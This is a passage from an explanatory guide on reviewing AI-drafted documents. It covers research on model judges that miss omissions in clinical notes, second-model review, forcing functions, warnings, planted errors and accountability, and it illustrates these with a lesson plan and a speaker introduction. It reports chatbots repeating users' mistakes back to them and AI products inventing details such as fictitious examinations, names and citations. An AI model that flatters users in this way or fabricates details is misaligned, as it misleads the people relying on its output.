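Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of the judge, varying whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. The versions reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing content.

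A real reviewer doesn't have a perfect copy of the draft to compare it with, so the researchers also measured how often judges flagged notes on their own. The version that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with missing content and 6.5% of complete ones. Another version flagged 42.3% of the incomplete notes, but also 32.1% of the complete ones.

Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers' own company used a judge whose instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Explicitly asking the judge to report omissions raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from 13.1%, with the line only deleted, to 25.6%. However, the judge flagged 12.1% of complete notes under every wording.

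Missing facts are harder for a judge to catch than false statements because the draft contains no sentence to compare with the source. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models were much better at finding insertions than deletions, even when they had both the original and the edited version of a document. The models improved when the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder, but a teacher couldn't do that without already knowing where the gaps in her plan were.

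### Listing the facts first

Judges did better when they first listed what the note should contain and then looked for each item. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One was a series of separate model calls, which they call a pipeline:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another call removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by how serious it would be to leave them out.
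3. A third call reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A final call searches again for the absent facts and has to quote the note if it finds one.
5. The software flags the note if a critical fact is still absent.

The alternative was one long prompt that told a single model to make the list and check it in the same answer. An optimisation program had written this prompt by repeatedly revising an earlier one in response to its mistakes. The prompt worked only when the researchers let the model write out long reasoning before answering.

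| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with missing content flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer sees | The missing fact, its seriousness and the passage in the transcript | A score below 10 |

Both methods still missed most of the incomplete notes. They did worst when a fact was missing from its usual heading but appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes and the single prompt flagged four. A doctor who looked only under the usual heading would not find the fact, although one could argue that these notes were complete.

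The pipeline did better partly because it applied a rule about critical facts instead of averaging the results for the whole list. In an average, one missing fact among 38 would hardly have changed the score. On a subset of the notes, the rule found 20.6% of the incomplete ones, while a threshold on the average found 7.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

A list of required facts is a poor test for false statements, because a note can include every fact on the list and still contain a false sentence. The pipeline's discrimination on added or altered content was only 0.66, so anyone using it would need a separate check for false claims. The single prompt, which also told the model to compare every statement in the note with the transcript, reached 0.98.

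The results changed on 261 notes from commercial products. At the original settings, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a known omission and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the flags on the other notes may have been correct, because nobody had established that those notes were complete. After the researchers adjusted the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of notes with a known omission and 5.2% of the others.

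Fox and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Composo, designed the pipeline themselves. A physician reviewed ten cases where the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which. He sided with the pipeline every time, but he was also a co-author. Most of the judges ran on one OpenAI model. The researchers repeated some tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, and it was also much weaker on missing content.

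### A list for the circuit plan

The languages teacher could use the same approach without special software:

1. She gives a chatbot the syllabus objective and the textbook pages, but not the plan, and asks what a fifty-minute lesson must include, with equipment and safety.
2. She deletes items that don't belong in this lesson and marks the essential ones.
3. In a new conversation, she supplies the edited list and the plan. For each item, she asks the chatbot to quote the sentence that covers it or to write "absent".
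4. She reads the quoted sentences and checks the absent items against the textbook.

Part of the result might look like this:

| Item on the list | What the plan contains |
|---|---|
| A bulb lights only in an unbroken loop. | A correct statement. |
| The current is the same all the way round a single loop. | Absent. The plan claims that the first bulb uses some of it up. |
| Each group has enough leads to join the parts. | Three leads for four parts. |
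| Pupils must not join the two ends of the cell without a bulb. | Absent. |

This list would expose all three faults in the plan, including the missing warning, which she could not find by checking the plan's sentences. But the method works only if the right items are on the list. Nobody has published a test of it on lesson plans, which may be harder to check than clinical notes because a textbook chapter covers far more than any one lesson should, while a transcript limits what belongs in a note.

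In the clinical study, a crude version of the method listed about 62 facts per consultation without removing the unimportant ones, and it flagged 98.7% of complete notes. Similarly, a chatbot that turned a whole textbook chapter into requirements would find something missing from every lesson plan. The second step, removing unimportant items, is therefore essential, but it requires some of the subject knowledge the teacher lacks. She could ask the physics teacher to spend five minutes on the list.

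The hydrologist can make his list without a chatbot. If he wrote down that an introduction needs the speaker's name, post, field and the subject of her talk, he would notice that the draft doesn't mention the talk.

### Counting faults in three products

In the companion study *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues also used model judges to count the faults in 565 clinical notes, which three commercial products had written from 142 consultations. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, searched every note twelve times, mostly for one kind of fault at a time. It found 13,678 possible faults and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute those 5,898, and a third model settled disagreements.

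After this process, 618 faults remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. One note recorded half the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had prescribed. Some notes of telephone consultations described physical examinations that could not have taken place. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. In such notes, the products filled a gap with an invented detail, as in the false biographies of speakers. The products had no patient records to consult, and if invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%.

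Two clinicians checked separate samples of suspected faults without knowing which ones the models had rejected. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of the 21 surviving faults in one sample, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in the other. But they also upheld all 13 rejected faults in their samples. The models may have rejected many real faults, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected fault.

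The choice of judge also affected the count. In a sample of 115 notes, Claude Opus 5 alone found faults in 27.8% and GPT-5.5 alone in 54.8%, although both had the same strict instructions. A school that asked two chatbots how many of its worksheets contained mistakes might get very different answers, even from recent models.

### When a second model helps

If one judge misses an error, a judge from another company might find it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 documents with five planted errors each. The documents were computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written all of them. There were ten review conditions:

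| Reviewer | What it received | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the document, in the same conversation | The request, the document and the earlier conversation | 1 |
| The same model, reviewing a second time | The same material and its first review | 1 |
| The same model, in a new session | The request and the document | 1 |
| The same model, in a new session | The document only | 1 |
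| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 | The request and the document | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 | The document only | 3 |

Song ran each condition three times on every document, which made 900 reviews. A single review by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, was not significantly better than a review by the original model in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest, was no better than the original model.

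Combining reviews gave a clearer result. Two reviews by the original model in new sessions together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews found, so the improvement may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one missed. If the two have catch rates a and b, and both find a share s of the errors, then

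combined catch rate = a + b − s

Suppose two reviews each catch 40% of the errors. If they catch errors independently, they have 16% of the errors in common and catch 64% together. If they catch exactly the same errors, the second review adds nothing. In Song's experiment, reviews by the original model and by the other companies' models overlapped less than repeated reviews by one model, but they still had many findings in common.

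Different companies' models can make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. Song cites work by Kim and colleagues, who examined more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more closely related errors. If an old conference page gives the wrong year for a speaker's medal, two chatbots that rely on that page will both approve an error that checking her CV would reveal.

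Song's experiment used fairly recent models as well as the older Gemini ones, but its records have gaps. The raw output from the original model's reviews has not survived. Song excluded one set of 30 reviews after discovering that most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The result needs to be repeated independently.

### Judges that find errors and invent others

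A judge can also have a high catch rate and still waste the reviewer's time. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, a collection of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. Some errors, such as a date of 30 February, take only general knowledge to spot. Others involve the wrong financial term, or a growth figure in the text that contradicts a table elsewhere in the document.

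The table compares GPT-4o, the best model they tested, with people.

| Kind of error | Found by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's flags that were right | Found by people | People's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every kind than people did, but most of its flags were wrong. He and colleagues combine the share of errors found (R) and the share of correct flags (P) into one figure:

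F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

By this measure, people scored 64% and GPT-4o scored 48%. These totals don't show that GPT-4o had the higher catch rate.

The benchmark may somewhat favor GPT-4o, which generated the planted errors from experts' examples and helped to screen them. But the scoring was strict, because a flag counted as correct only if the model also named the right type of error. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures don't show how well a current model would do.

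False alarms are a particular problem for a reviewer with partial expertise. If a chatbot raises ten objections to the circuit plan and three are right, a physics teacher can quickly dismiss the other seven. The languages teacher has to look up all ten, because accepting them unchecked would spoil seven sentences while correcting three.

Older open models had the opposite problem when they reviewed research papers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, placed 145 errors in 55 papers and asked two such models for ordinary reviews. The models found 12.1% of the errors. Asking them to cross-check numbers, claims and figures raised this to 22.2%. They also gave scores of about 7 out of 10 or higher to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected, with an average score of 3.4. When the models received only the text of a paper, half of their reviews still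 described its figures.

### Oak's automated checks on lesson materials

Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that provides lessons for schools in England, has tested a model judge on teaching material. Its AI lesson planner, Aila, draws on Oak's own lessons, and a separate judge scores the lessons Aila drafts for accuracy, age suitability, bias and other qualities. In *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?*, Clark, Dowland and colleagues describe running the judge on 4,985 lessons in English, maths, science, history and geography. The judge gave low marks for the quality of the incorrect options in multiple-choice questions.

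To see whether teachers agreed, Oak asked 20 of its own staff, all qualified teachers, to rate 311 questions in their subjects from 1 to 5 for how similar each question's answers were to one another. Pupils can often guess the right answer if it is the only positive statement or repeats words from the question. Good wrong options reflect common misconceptions. In a quiz on circuits, "the second bulb is dimmer because the first has used up some current" would be an excellent wrong option, but it would be an error for the answer key to mark it as right.

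Oak then added the teachers' reasons and some examples to the judge's instructions. Agreement between the judge and the teachers rose from 0.17 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average squared difference between their ratings fell from 3.83 to 2.95. That still left a typical gap of about 1.7 points on the five-point scale, so the judge's ratings remained a poor substitute for the teachers'.

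Oak was evaluating its own product, and it compared the judge with teachers only on the design of quiz options, so the comparison does not show how often the judge detects a false statement. Oak also added what it had learned from the teachers' ratings to Aila's instructions, and reports that the quiz questions improved. The judge identified wrong options as a weak area. Finding such weaknesses may be a better use for this kind of tool than approving individual lessons, because a judge that is unreliable about one question can still reveal a pattern across thousands.

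### What these aids do to the reviewer

Reviewers can become less careful when a model judge finds nothing missing. Suppose that 40% of lesson plans lack something important and that the list-first pipeline works as well on them as it did on the constructed clinical notes. A flag would then raise the chance that something important is missing to about 86%, but the absence of a flag would lower it only to 34%. That is still too high for a teacher to treat an unflagged plan as approved.

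Written explanations can also mislead. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people recruited online checked factual claims. Some read a model's explanation of why a claim was true or false, and others read passages from a search engine. Those who read explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong.

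The researchers then had the model argue both for and against each claim. People followed wrong explanations less often, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who used the search results. Giving people both search results and explanations was no better than giving them search results alone. The model was an early version of ChatGPT. A current one would give fewer wrong explanations, but that would not necessarily make people better at noticing those that remain.

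Highlighting doubtful passages seems more promising. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people research products with a model's help. Some saw coloured marks on information that might be wrong, which helped them spot incorrect information substantially more often and make better decisions. Such marks help only if they fall on the right sentences. A model that was confident about the second bulb would leave that sentence unmarked, and the teacher might then trust it more.

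Links to sources can also raise trust even when nobody checks them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) by showing people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less. An introduction with five links after the speaker's name may therefore look well researched to an organiser who hasn't opened any of them.

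*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared whole arrangements of people and models at assessing whether published results in quantitative social science can be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without it. AI assistance might still be worthwhile if it saved time. The finding comes from research, where a checker can often rerun an analysis and see whether the numbers match. The languages teacher can similarly test the claim about the second bulb by building the circuit, whatever the judge's verdict.

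## Which ways of reviewing catch more errors?

Building the circuit gives the languages teacher an answer that doesn't depend on the draft. Most procedures for careful reviewing are likewise meant to make the reviewer work out an answer, or find one in a standard, instead of judging whether the draft sounds right. Researchers have tested several of these procedures, mostly on puzzles and short decisions. People using them often accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones.

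### Answering before seeing the model's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they settle on an answer, such as the checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" that doctors use. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with AI advice on 199 Americans recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals.

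Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they chose first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
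| Right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Over all meals, forcing made no significant difference. The averages imply that users with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right, with about 67% of answers right compared with 72%. The three designs performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

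Deciding before seeing the AI's advice didn't protect people much from its errors in a later experiment with harder questions. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from the American law school admission test, then showed them advice from GPT-4o and let them answer again. When ordinary advice was wrong and differed from a person's first answer, people switched to it 56% of the time. Only 36% of all first answers were right, so many of those people had started with a wrong answer.

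A teacher can write just the objectives before reading the chatbot's lesson plan, since writing the whole plan would leave her no use for the draft. She can also solve the quiz questions with the answer key covered. Either way, she then needs to choose between her answer and the chatbot's. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested forcing designs on people who were writing answers based on a source document. Some participants added the AI's text to their own correct answers even when the two conflicted.

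### Questions about the draft's assumptions

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing on longer documents, which makes it more relevant to lesson plans. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. Each task came with a list of the AI's proposed steps and a draft based on them. Three of the five lists contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

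Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps. Others had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts significantly less often than those who answered the "what if" question. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the result doesn't show that either exercise is better than none. After the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the order reversed, and people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. The evidence for the assumptions exercise is therefore weak, although the abstract recommends it.

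Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not make them significantly more accurate. A school that asked its teachers which review routine they found useful could easily choose one that catches no additional errors.

### Warnings and coloured marks

Bo and colleagues also compared three ways of changing the advice itself. One added a reminder to verify the information, another used red or pink to mark words the model had generated with low confidence, and the third gave the reasoning but left out the final answer. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

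| Form of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Resisted it when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words marked | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio is

share of right advice followed / share of wrong advice followed

and a person who couldn't tell right advice from wrong would score 1. Only the reminder improved the ratio significantly. It also took hardly any extra time, whereas marking words and leaving out the answer both slowed people down significantly. On a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, none of the three changes improved the ratio, and leaving out the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly on either task.

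The reminder may have worked because it was new to the participants, who saw it only a few times. Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a message that never changes. Many chatbots already show a similar reminder under every conversation, and the teacher has probably stopped reading it.

Telling people to be suspicious can also backfire. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. The results may differ from those for reminders to verify because a reminder gives the reader something to do, while urging distrust only changes an attitude. The tasks were also very different.

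### Lessons about how AI works

A short lesson on how ChatGPT works did not reduce over-reliance on its wrong advice among 36 Estonian students in their last year of school (Puppart and Aru, 2025, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*). About half the students read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely, which took 4.3 minutes on average. The others read only a brief general introduction. All of them then solved eight mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of which was wrong.

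Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct advice, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. Students who took longer to decide accepted less wrong advice and rejected more correct advice, so extra time didn't clearly help them tell the two apart.

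This tradeoff would be poor for a mostly accurate draft. Suppose the percentages applied to a lesson plan with 60 claims, of which 3% are wrong. A teacher who had taken the lesson would catch one more error in about every eight plans, but she would doubt ten more correct claims in every plan. Looking these up would take her 20 minutes, at two minutes each. If she deleted them instead, the plan would lose ten correct claims.

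The experiment had too few students to rule out a substantial benefit. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier studies in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice. One of the texts warned specifically that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. The result may also depend on the lesson and the task. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that teaching students about AI improved how they managed their use of a language model in a science task.

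In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied lessons on AI literacy and on how to write prompts. When users made mistakes, the chatbot often repeated those mistakes in its advice, and the users then did worse on the task. The lessons reduced this copying but did not stop it. A teacher who asks a chatbot to "explain why the second bulb is dimmer" may therefore get an explanation that repeats her own misconception. She would do better to ask which bulb is brighter, if either, without saying what she believes.

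Money didn't help either in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, where a bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect.

### The standard beside the draft

A reviewer with the right textbook page in view has less to remember and less reason to skip a check. Farooq and colleagues propose that AI tools for teachers prompt for the relevant standard before drafting, then show it next to the draft. They haven't tested the idea, but people who label errors for research already work this way. For *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of AI-written texts with their unsupported passages marked, trained annotators saw the source material and the model's responses on one page. The two annotators who independently checked each response agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of passages, so some disagreement remained even with the source in view.

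Links to sources are a weaker version of the same arrangement. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people trust suggestions whether they were right or wrong, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues, who found that even random citations raised trust. The two results are compatible if links help people who open them but mislead people who only look at how many there are.

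*The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module, suggests that reviewers can check a source more quickly by asking the chatbot to quote the exact words it relied on, then looking for those words in the document itself. The module recommends this for criticisms that an AI makes of someone's work, but states that nobody has tested whether it fixes the problem. The method would work equally well for a claim about a speaker's career, because a quotation is easy to search for.

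Giving the model the source before it drafts makes it much more likely to write the right date, because the date is already in the text it is working from. The reviewer also has the source ready to check the draft against. But drafts written from supplied material still contain errors. The models in *RAGTruth* had the source and still added unsupported statements, as did the products that wrote clinical notes from transcripts in Fox and colleagues' study.

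### A checklist by type of claim

Different kinds of claims need different checks, and a checklist saves the reviewer from working out the right check each time. The checklist below covers both running examples.

| Type of claim | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Name, date, number or job title | Which line of the source gives exactly this, and is the source current? |
| Explanation | Does the textbook compare the same things, and can I try it out? |
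| Instruction or list of equipment | Does it work when I follow it literally? |
| "First", "only" or "most" | Which source compares this with the alternatives? |
| Book, article or link | Does it exist, and does it contain what the draft attributes to it? |
| Missing content | What would I have listed before I read the draft? |

Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which forcing functions, a category that includes checklists, improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about their biases did. This evidence is indirect, because diagnosing a patient differs from reviewing a draft. There seems to be no trial of a checklist sorted by type of claim on AI-written documents. People will probably tick some boxes without looking. Asking the reviewer to write down a page number or a line of the CV would make that harder but take longer.

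### Planted errors as a management tool

Reviewers become less watchful when errors are rare, so an organisation could deliberately add some to the drafts they check. Airport security services already do something similar, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener that the weapon was not real. The idea has some experimental support. Wolfe's laboratory reported in 2007 that short training periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again.

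A head of department could ask a colleague to plant a few mistakes in AI-drafted plans and keep a list of them. The teachers would know about the scheme but not which plans were affected. Their results would also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain:

errors remaining = r × (1 − a) / a

where r is the number of real errors a teacher has corrected and a is the share of planted errors she has found. If she finds 12 of 20 planted errors in a term, a is 0.6. If she also corrects nine real errors, there were probably about 15, and six remain.

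The estimate is imprecise. If a teacher catches 12 out of 20 planted errors, a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so between two and 16 real errors could remain. The formula also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Planted spelling mistakes, for example, would be easy to find and would inflate every teacher's catch rate. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o write plausible errors of a specified kind, and a teacher's colleague could do the same and check the result.

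The scheme risks letting a planted error reach a class, so the colleague with the list has to check every affected plan before anyone teaches from it. They should also count the correct sentences that the teacher changed, or the scheme will reward people who distrust everything. Researchers have planted errors in drafts mainly to measure reviewers, so we can only guess whether the scheme would keep teachers attentive.

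### A full review of the circuit plan

Suppose the circuit plan ends with a three-question quiz whose answer key has the second bulb in a loop dimmer than the first. The languages teacher could review the plan as follows.

| Step | What it reveals | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She puts the plan aside, copies the objective from the syllabus, and only then compares it with the plan's. | The plan's objective on circuit diagrams matches. | Teachers' experience in Karnataka and Punjab, but no trial |
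| 2. Before rereading the plan, she lists what the syllabus, the textbook and the school's safety rules require. | The warning about joining the ends of the cell without a bulb is missing. | Experiments with models checking clinical notes, none with teachers |
| 3. She covers the answer key and solves every quiz question. | Nothing yet, because she shares the misconception. | Experiments on other tasks, with mixed results |
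| 4. She looks up every claim about electricity with the textbook open beside the plan. | The current is the same all the way round, so the second bulb is not dimmer. | Mostly reasoning |
| 5. She does the activity with exactly the equipment listed. | Three leads don't complete the loop. | Reasoning |
| 6. She searches the plan for other places where each error appears. | The answer key repeats the mistake about the bulbs. | Reasoning |

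The third step fails here because the teacher makes the same mistake as the chatbot. If she solves the question in her head, she will get the answer in the key and may feel surer of it than before. Solving a question independently is a good check only if the reviewer can solve it correctly.

For the same reason, the fourth step covers every claim about electricity, including those she feels sure of. She last studied the subject at fifteen, so her confidence is a poor guide to which claims need checking. Reading through the textbook's section on simple circuits is quicker than searching for each claim, because she may be able to check a dozen of them against a few pages.

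If the textbook is unclear, she can run a test with the equipment. Real bulbs of the same type sometimes differ slightly, so one may look dimmer. If so, she should swap them. If the same bulb is still dimmer after the swap, the cause is the bulb, not its place in the loop.

To avoid overcorrection, she can mark doubtful sentences on the first reading and change them only when a standard or a test contradicts them. She would then keep the statement about *circuitus* even if the error about the bulbs had made her suspicious of the whole plan. This rule is also based on reasoning.

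Suppose the first two steps take ten minutes, the quiz five, the textbook check fifteen and the activity ten. The total is 40 minutes, at which point drafting with AI no longer saved her any time in the earlier example. If she has less time, she should keep the safety list and the textbook check, because a wrong explanation or a hot cell would do more harm than a missing lead, which she could fetch from the cupboard.

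### A full review of the speaker's introduction

The hydrologist has an easier task because one document, the speaker's CV, covers most of the claims. His first draft gave the wrong year for her doctorate and listed a post she had left. He can start again from the CV instead of repairing the draft.

| Step | What it reveals | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. He asks the speaker for a current CV, the title of her talk and the pronunciation of her name. | The first draft had left out the talk. | Reasoning |
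| 2. He removes private details from the CV, gives the rest to the chatbot with the title, and tells it to use nothing else and to mark any gaps. | The new draft gives 2011 for the doctorate and leaves out the water institute. | Indirect, from studies of drafts written from sources |
| 3. He writes the matching line of the CV beside every claim. | The draft says that she "advises" a government commission, but the CV shows that she left it in 2022. | Indirect, from annotators who worked with the source in view |
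| 4. He deletes or weakens every claim without a source. | "The first to map" the country's fossil groundwater becomes "mapped". | Reasoning |
| 5. He sends the text to the speaker and asks her to confirm it. | She has changed jobs since she wrote the CV. | Reasoning |

The error about the commission is typical of a draft written from a good source. The model named the right person and the right commission but changed the tense. A hydrologist who only checked that the commission appeared on the CV would miss the error, so he has to compare the whole claim with the CV, including the dates.

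Tracing the ten claims in an introduction takes less than two minutes at ten seconds each. The speaker will take longer to reply, so the person introducing her should write to her several days before the lecture.

He should also ask her specific questions, such as whether her job title is current, whether the medal has the right name and whether she would like anything left out. If he sends a busy speaker two polished paragraphs and asks only "Is this all right?", she may skim them, as any reviewer might. She is the best authority on her own career but not on whether anyone mapped the groundwater before her, so the hydrologist needs to search the literature if he wants to put "first" back in.

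## Do more reviewers and formal responsibility help?

When the hydrologist sends his text to the speaker, he adds a second reviewer who knows things he doesn't. Many organisations expect a second reviewer to find what the first missed, and hold whoever signs a document responsible for it. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly with simulated cockpits and images rather than documents.

### Two people in a simulated cockpit

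*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) examined whether crews resist automation bias better than individuals do. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. The 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs, did the flight task from the 1999 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Burdick, with accurate gauges and a fallible automated aid. The aid failed to announce an event six times and gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted six times.

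On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they could not watch the gauges all the time. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

The researchers also varied the training. They told some crews that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also had to check, but first learned about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. The first group followed 3.84 wrong instructions on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Learning about the errors helped, but these crews still followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the others. Adding "Verify"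 to every instruction made no difference, whereas the reminder in Bo and colleagues' study helped participants with logic questions.

### Reviewing after someone else

Documents usually pass from one reviewer to the next. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites a 1997 experiment in which people checked a document for errors. They spent less time on it and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when the earlier reviewer was less reliable.

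Psychologists call such a drop in effort social loafing. Cymek looked for it in 57 people who searched images, modelled on mammograms, for a rare letter. Some worked alone, some were first inspectors, and the rest were second inspectors, who saw marks that Cymek had placed but attributed to a first inspector. The marks were all correct for the first 240 images, then stopped appearing for the last 80, which contained nine targets.

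Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent 8.9. Second inspectors found about three of the nine unmarked targets, roughly as many as people working alone. Even so, pairs found 67% of the nine, while individuals found 36%. In a separate experiment, second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks, and pairs found 71% of the targets compared with 40% for individuals. Hiding the marks therefore made little difference to the share of targets that pairs found.

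In an earlier experiment by Cymek, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system alongside other tasks, either alone or in pairs. Partners who expected only a team result each found on average 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together found no more than one person did. When partners expected individual feedback, they monitored as carefully as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did.

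Workload may explain part of the difference, since a second reading adds to the time spent on a document, whereas Skitka's co-pilots had sums to do. But the second reader's knowledge probably matters more for a lesson plan. If two languages teachers each have a 10% chance of catching an error about electricity, the chance that at least one catches it is 19% if they catch errors independently, and lower if both wrongly believe that bulbs use up current. If the second reader is instead a physics teacher who catches 90% of such errors, the chance is 91%.

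### Which kinds of accountability reduce errors

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result, but it depends on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A teacher whose head only asks whether next week's plans are in the folder is accountable only for putting them there.

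Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found, by contrast, that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case a rule that makes everyone sign would not make everyone as careful.

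*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* gives more support to formal accountability. When 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation, they made more mistakes with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one right 80% of the time. The difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

Feeling responsible doesn't guarantee attention either. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which people looking for defects alongside a robot believed they had taken responsibility for the task but searched less attentively than people working alone.

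### False references that passed through several hands

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte, a large consulting firm, to review the system behind its compliance rules for people on welfare. Deloitte completed its final report in July 2025, and the department published it. Its errors included citations of academic papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025).

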